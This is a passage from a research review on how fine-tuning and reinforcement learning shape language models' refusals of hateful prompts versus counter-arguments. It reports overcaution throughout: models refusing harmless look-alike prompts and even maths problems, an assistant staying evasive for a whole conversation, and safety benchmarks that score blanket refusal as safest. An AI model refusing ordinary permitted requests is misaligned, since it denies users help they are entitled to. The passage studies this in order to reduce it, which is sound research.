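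They measured sensitivity by the size of the gradient. Scalena and colleagues used attribution entropy, which doesn't reflect gradient size, so their analysis would have missed a decline in sensitivity.

Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models also separated safe from unsafe instructions more clearly than their base versions. This result supports the clustering but not the ranking of the methods, because each chat model had gone through several kinds of training.

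### Where refusal is located

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without reinforcement learning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's fully trained instruct model. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, the supervised version 99% and the instruct model 98%.

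Du and colleagues also calculated a "refusal direction" for each version, the difference between its average representations of harmful and harmless requests. Adding the supervised version's direction to the instruct model's representations made it refuse 98% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The two trained versions came from different developers, so they aren't successive stages of one training process. But they seem to have acquired a similar mechanism for refusing, and supervised fine-tuning was enough to create it.

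In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights responsible for refusals. They copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then tested the modified model on harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. In one pair of models, copying the MLP weights transferred 17 to 27 refusals out of 30, depending on the test set, compared with 2 to 10 for the attention weights. The second pair also favored the MLPs. When they added groups of four MLP layers one at a time, layers 8 to 11 always came first.

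Copying the MLPs could also transfer needless refusals. In the first pair, the combined model refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while copying the attention weights caused no needless refusals. Neither method caused any in the second pair, but that test had only five harmless prompts.

Researchers could use these findings to check whether detoxification has restricted a model. If the model's representations of hateful prompts have moved along the refusal direction, it has probably become less toxic partly by learning to refuse. Restriction is possible even without this movement, because a model can also avoid a prompt by changing the subject, which may depend on a different mechanism.

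### A patching test for counter-narrative models

Bonaldi and colleagues' study of attention comes closest to an internal analysis of counter-narrative fine-tuning. In their models, attention averaged 0.013 on words that mattered in the hateful statement and 0.008 on its other words. This suggests that the models used relevant parts of the prompt, but the researchers didn't compare the models before and after training or relate attention to toxicity.

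Activation patching could test more directly how the model uses the prompt. Du and colleagues use a version of it for factual statements. They take two sentences that differ at one point, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and copy the model's internal representation of one word in the true sentence into its processing of the false one. If the model then judges the false sentence to be true, that representation carries the relevant fact.

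The same could work with two hateful statements, for example that migrants only come for the benefits and that they only come for the housing. The researcher would copy the representation of "housing" into the model's processing of the first statement, then measure

log [P(reply about housing) / P(reply about benefits)]

A large increase would mean the reply depends on the specific claim. If the model gives stock replies, patching should barely change them. Researchers could run the test before and after each kind of training, with the same pairs of statements, to see whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to the claim. As with the swap test, they would still have to check the replies for toxicity and stance.

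## Training for refusal or for engagement with either method

Scalena and colleagues' two methods differed in both the training algorithm and the behavior they encouraged, but developers can choose these separately. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse if the replies it trains on are refusals, and reinforcement learning can teach it to argue if arguments earn the most reward.

Researchers have used both supervised training and reinforcement learning to teach models either to refuse or to engage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used supervised training to teach refusal, whereas Scalena and colleagues used it with DIALOCONAN's counter-narratives. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two assistants that Anthropic trained with reinforcement learning, an earlier one that learned to evade sensitive questions and a later one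 that explained its objections.

| | Toward refusal | Toward engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lu and colleagues: harmful prompts paired with refusals | Scalena and colleagues: hateful statements paired with counter-narratives |
| Reinforcement learning | Anthropic's earlier assistant: a reward based on raters who preferred evasive replies | Bai and colleagues: a reward based on a language model's choices between mostly non-evasive replies |

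### Over-refusal after supervised training

Over-refusal means refusing harmless prompts, often because they resemble harmful ones. "How to kill a Python process" contains a violent word, but it is a question about software.

Lu and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal written by GPT-4o, into 20,000 ordinary training examples. After fine-tuning, their two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, refused more than 90% of harmful prompts. But they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

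Their explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the model's replies to similar prompts. If the model learns to refuse prompt x, the change for another prompt x′ is roughly

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similar the gradients for the two prompts are. K is high when a change to the weights that affects the reply to x also affects the reply to x′. The researchers found that K between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes stayed high throughout fine-tuning. They reduced over-refusal by first training the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, and only then teaching it to refuse.

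The same could happen with hate speech. "Migrants only come for the benefits" and "What benefits can migrants claim?" share most of their content words, so a model trained to refuse the statement might also refuse the question.

### Refusal triggers under both methods

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a prompt a model learns to refuse. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from their training prompts. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about how to get documents from the cabinet legally and securely. The harmless wording that remains is a "refusal trigger" if the model has learned to associate it with refusing.

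A version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little rejected 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts before training and all of them after supervised training on refusals alone. When refusals had a weight of only 0.2 in the loss and ordinary examples had the rest, it still rejected 71%. Loose paraphrases that dropped some details lowered this to 45%.

The researchers then compared two sets of harmless examples to train on alongside the refusals. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions with answers, and the other was a set of 248 examples built from the cleaned-up prompts. They used each set with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, starting from the same Llama model. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each version refused and, in the last row, the share of harmful prompts it did not refuse.

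| Prompts | Before | Supervised, Alpaca | Supervised, matched | Reinforcement, Alpaca | Reinforcement, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmless look-alikes (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SQL tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmful prompts not refused (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

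The training method made almost no difference to how often the model refused the harmless prompts that were hardest to tell apart from harmful ones. The choice of harmless training examples mattered much more, but even with the better set, the model refused more than half of these prompts.

The method did matter for prompts unlike the harmful ones. With Alpaca, the supervised model refused nearly all mathematics problems, while the model trained with reinforcement learning refused none. This fits Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model closer to its starting point. The rates depend on the set-up, since Lu and colleagues also used Alpaca and saw far less over-refusal.

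Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching replies for typical phrases and counted a harmful prompt as a successful attack if the reply contained none, so a model that rebutted a hateful claim without apologizing or declining would have failed the safety test. Developers who use such a score to choose between models will tend to choose the one that refuses more.

### How raters rewarded evasion at Anthropic

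Anthropic's earlier assistant learned from human comparisons of replies, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. It often refused to answer controversial questions, with stock replies like "I can't answer that". After one objectionable message, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to crowd workers rewarding evasive replies to harmful messages.

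The workers' instructions probably contributed. Anthropic had at first asked them to choose the more harmless reply, and an empty answer is rarely the more harmful of two. For the later study, the researchers told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two equally harmless replies. Under these instructions, the harmlessness score of an assistant trained on the old comparisons fell late in training. The reward model had learned the old preference, and the researchers suspect that training with it made the assistant increasingly evasive, which the new raters penalized.

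### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would still refuse harmful requests but would always explain why. They replaced human judgments of harmlessness with judgments by a language model, guided by 16 short written principles. The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage:

1. A model trained only to be helpful replies to a harmful prompt.
2. The same model criticizes its reply according to one of the principles, then rewrites it. It does this four times.
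3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten replies, together with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the better one according to a principle.
5. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

In one example, the original reply recommends an app for hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The rewritten reply advises against the hacking because it would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers found that rewritten replies were rarely evasive, so the supervised stage already taught the model to engage with requests rather than evade them. The reinforcement learning stage then made the model considerably more harmless.

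They describe the final model as "virtually never evasive" and support this with sample replies. Crowd workers also judged it more harmless than the assistants trained on human feedback, but the workers' instructions favored replies that included an explanation, which the new method aimed to produce.

The supervised stage probably also helped prevent evasion in the second stage, because by then the model seldom gave evasive replies that the reward could reinforce. Applying the same principles to a model that usually refused might have led to a different result.

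Training for too long brought back stock phrases. The over-trained model reacted too harshly to some prompts and added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said that the idea was false and harmful, but ended with a line that would fit almost any prompt: "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are". Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help, as did training the reward model on the judge's degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no.

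### A reward for stance, argument quality and low toxicity

Constitutional AI is a method for general assistants. CoARL, by contrast, is a system designed to write counterspeech. Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, first taught a FLAN-T5 model to explain what makes statements offensive. They then fine-tuned it on 9,532 replies to hateful statements, each written to inform, question, denounce or respond positively. Finally, they used PPO with the reward

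r = [(1 − PC)/2 + AQ + (1 − T)] / 3

PC is a classifier's estimate of whether the reply supports the hateful statement (1) or opposes it (−1). AQ is the argument's quality and T is its toxicity, both scored from 0 to 1. The invented scores below show how this reward differs from one based on toxicity alone.

| Reply to a hateful statement | PC | AQ | T | Reward, toxicity only | Reward, all three |
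|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Polite agreement | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Stock disapproval | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Counter-argument that quotes the insult | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The toxicity reward ranks the counter-argument last, and the combined reward ranks it first, but only 0.05 ahead of stock disapproval. The lead is small because condemning a statement is also a way of opposing it, and only the stance score depends on the statement. The other two parts of the reward, including argument quality, ignore it. In the earlier example with bland and arguing replies, such differences in reward determined which kind became dominant.

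Hengle and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the reward missing. Stance scores range from −1 to 1, and lower scores mean clearer opposition to the hateful statement.

| Training | Stance | Argument quality | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | −0.112 | 0.815 | 0.101 |
| All three rewards | −0.130 | 0.824 | 0.067 |
| Without stance | −0.107 | 0.815 | 0.071 |
| Without argument quality | −0.129 | 0.804 | 0.076 |
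| Without toxicity | −0.130 | 0.823 | 0.107 |

With all three rewards, reinforcement learning cut toxicity by a third, and the replies opposed the hateful statements at least as clearly as before. Removing the toxicity reward left stance and argument quality almost unchanged, so reducing toxicity doesn't seem to have weakened the arguments. However, the changes in stance and argument quality are tiny and could vary between training runs.

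Human evaluators saw a larger improvement. The 35 evaluators preferred CoARL to the version with only supervised training 81% of the time for effective argument and 72% of the time for addressing the hateful statement's subject, false claims or stereotypes. Reinforcement learning therefore appears to have increased engagement in this model, which could already write counterspeech.

### Three methods on the same counterspeech task

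Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to get one chat model, Llama 2 7B, to write replies that would calm a conversation. They trained one classifier to predict whether a reply would lead to civil discussion, and another to predict whether the hateful user would return with a non-hateful comment. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 2 for the best predicted outcome, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst.

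The table shows results on hateful Reddit comments. "New words" are words that never appear in the replies crowd workers wrote for the same dataset.

| Method | Replies not empty | Civil discussion predicted | Non-hateful return predicted | New words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 83% | 23% | 18% | 5,384 |
| Prompt asking for civility, best of ten replies | 92% | 86% | 55% | 8,024 |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 100% | 23% | 48% | 1,982 |
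| Fine-tuning on the crowd workers' replies | 100% | 11% | 42% | 147 |
| Reinforcement learning for civility | 100% | 77% | 71% | 5,575 |
| Fine-tuning on the crowd workers' replies, then reinforcement learning for civility | 100% | 30% | 48% | 0 |

Llama 2 sometimes avoided responding to a comment by returning an empty reply. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, every version always wrote something, but some of those replies could still have been refusals.

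Reinforcement learning did much better than fine-tuning on the outcomes predicted by classifiers, but the same classifiers supplied its reward, which gave it an advantage. The best-of-ten method also used them to choose its replies. The classifiers are only moderately accurate, and they predicted civil discussion for just 27% of the crowd workers' own replies.

Two raters who read 50 replies per method found smaller differences. They judged 80% of the replies from the CONAN model effective, compared with 72% for reinforcement learning and 54% for the best-of-ten prompt. They judged 68%, 76% and 88% relevant, respectively. With so few replies, the differences between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could easily be due to chance. The prompted replies were relevant but often unsuitable for social media, because the model wrote essays, letters or scripts for several speakers.

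Combining the two kinds of training gave the worst result. The version in the last row used no new words, and its ratio of distinct words to total words rounded to 0.00 over roughly 2,800 replies, so it must have given nearly the same reply every time. The model had already lost much of its variety in fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then seems to have narrowed it to one of the remaining stock replies. Fine-tuning first can make both good arguments and platitudes common enough for the reward to reinforce.

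Standard quality scores did not reveal this failure. An automatic measure of grammar, focus and repetition within each text gave this version 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the crowd workers' replies. Because the measure scores each text separately, a model can score highly by giving the same well-written sentence as every reply.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI changed its reward from whether a model refuses correctly to what its reply contains. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

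r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. Because the reward multiplies the two, a seriously unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is. A curt refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. If a refusal with good reasons and a useful alternative has h = 0.6, it earns 0.6. The safety-only reward in the Qwen3Guard experiment gave 1 to both, and that model ended up refusing almost everything.

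The researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one with this reward and one to refuse. They compared the models on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, including hate speech. The model trained with this reward was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and an explanation of the risks scores 2, so much of the gain may come from explaining the risks instead of only refusing.

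Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. Each helpfulness figure is the share of comparisons in which reviewers found that model strictly more helpful than the other.

| Comparison | Judged safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models: refusal training, safe-completions | 87%, 90% | 30%, 53% |
| Released models: o3, GPT-5 | 85%, 90% | 32%, 56% |

Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. The matched comparison is better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. It shows that reinforcement learning can make replies more informative without making them less safe if the reward scores a useful refusal above an empty one.

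Its relevance to counter-narratives is less direct. The human reviewers saw no prompts about hate speech, although the automatic tests showed a safety gain on malicious hate prompts. A user who makes a hateful statement rather than a request may also want only agreement, so a helpfulness score based on the user's goals might undervalue a good rebuttal. Developers would need to define helpfulness for such prompts, for example as giving a reader accurate information about the claim.

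### Whether guardrails weaken arguments

Safety measures can also weaken counterspeech without causing refusals. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B Instruct answer 227 posts from a white supremacist forum, with and without a guardrail. The guardrail was a system prompt, a short instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to be caring and truthful, avoid harmful or negative content, and promote fairness and positivity. They chose this version of Mistral because it seemed to have had no safety training, so the instruction was the only difference between the two conditions.

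Seventeen volunteers rated 235 replies on scales from 1 to 5. Replies written without the guardrail scored 3.38 for cogency (the amount and logic of their supporting arguments), while those written with it scored 3.04 (p = 0.017). The two sets barely differed in politeness or amount of factual information, and an automatic safety check rated them about equally safe.

Two replies to a post that calls a group of people uncivilized and without purpose show the difference in style. With the guardrail, the model called the statement harmful and unethical and urged readers to work for a fairer society. Without it, the model replied that there is no scientific evidence for the claim and that civilization depends on culture and cooperation. The difference was a matter of degree, since 41% of stock phrases such as "we should strive to" came from replies without the guardrail.

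The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The volunteers rated four qualities, and a strict correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which the cogency result narrowly misses. The instruction to avoid negative content may also have discouraged the model from contradicting anyone, so a better-worded guardrail might do no harm. The result also doesn't show what safety training would do, because this guardrail was a prompt.

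The instructions for the reply also affected its quality. Relevance was 3.98 when the researchers told the model to target the most hateful part of a post, and 3.50 when they named no target. Targeting the implied stereotype gave the highest average cogency, 3.38. But when they named no target, removing the guardrail raised cogency from 2.78 to 3.53, a larger gain than any choice of target produced.

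### Arguments for refusing and for engaging

The main argument for refusing is that it leaves little room for error. A short refusal doesn't repeat a slur, spread the claim it is answering or invent a statistic, as models trained on counter-narratives sometimes do. It also gives a user who wants a fight little to respond to. Even under OpenAI's safe-completion policy, the model is supposed to disengage politely when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

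A refusal can also spare the user a lecture, but only if it is brief. Most of the refusals Li and colleagues collected gave an ethical reason, which places the fault with the user, whereas citing the model's rules places it with the company. They argue that moral criticism on sensitive subjects may leave users feeling shamed or provoked. They base this on earlier research about how people refuse one another and how users react to chatbots, and didn't test it on users.

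The argument for engaging is that a refusal leaves the claim unanswered. Someone who asks whether one race is superior to another may have seen the idea online and want to know what is wrong with it. If the model only says "I can't answer that," they may conclude that there is no good answer. Bai and colleagues add that a model should be open about its reasons.

Studies mostly find that users prefer replies with some content to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people rated 3,840 replies to ambiguous questions. The researchers gave participants either a harmless reason for asking, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or a harmful one, such as wanting jokes to turn against a group of people. Replies that gave general information without usable detail more than halved negative reactions compared with flat refusals.

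However, participants liked full answers best, whether their assigned motive was harmless or harmful. The motive had almost no effect on their ratings, which depended mainly on whether the reply matched what they expected. When a user makes a hateful statement, the equivalent of a full answer is often agreement. A reward based only on user satisfaction could therefore teach a model to agree with hateful users.

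The participants were also playing a role, and they rated answers to questions, not rebuttals of their own views. The reviewers in OpenAI's study and the raters in Hong and colleagues' study were likewise judging other people's conversations. These results support giving reasons in general, but they don't show that arguing changes the minds of people who post hate, or that the people they attack would prefer it.

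Developers can train a model to refuse some prompts and engage with others. When a user only wants to provoke, a short refusal may be better than continuing to argue.

### Choices for a developer

The training data is the most practical place to start. Another model can write the refusals, but the dataset also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. In the study by Xue and colleagues, 248 matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than 22,000 general ones. Counter-narratives take experts longer to write, and a set full of platitudes can leave reinforcement learning with little else to reward. A developer with no budget for training could try a method such as the one in *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts a model's internal activity to make its refusals more constructive.

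Data that improves one model may not suit another. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned two reasoning models on a safety dataset derived from the model DeepSeek-R1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average safety score rose by 0.39 for a model also derived from DeepSeek-R1, but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite. Granite had less room to improve, but the researchers also found that the text was less familiar to it. A small trial on the intended model is therefore a better guide than the dataset's published results.

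Before reinforcement learning, the developer should check what the reward measures. One simple way is to write four replies to each of 50 hateful statements (a refusal, a stock disapproval, a polite agreement and a specific argument) and score all 200. If refusals score even slightly higher than arguments, the difference matters when the KL penalty is weak. The developer can correct it by letting the reward model see the prompt, adding a score for stance or relevance, or capping the reward for low toxicity.

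The choice of tests also matters, because some count refusal as safety. AIR-Bench, one of the two safety tests that Jia and colleagues used, relies on GPT-4o to judge how often a model refuses, and scores more refusals as safer. A model that always refused would therefore get a perfect score, while one that answered hateful claims with facts could score poorly. A fairer set of tests would combine different kinds of prompts about the same groups, with a good reply to each kind defined in advance.

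| Prompt | If the aim is refusal | If the aim is engagement |
|---|---|---|
| "Migrants only come for the benefits." | Decline briefly | Dispute the claim with a fact |
| "Write a post calling migrants parasites." | Decline briefly | Decline and explain what is wrong with the claim |
| "What benefits can migrants on a work visa claim?" | Answer the question | Answer the question |

The last row is the same for both aims. A refusal there indicates over-refusal, and an unrequested warning about stereotypes indicates that the model has learned to lecture. Running the set before and after each stage of training would show which stage introduced the problem. The developer should also run the swap test to catch stock replies.
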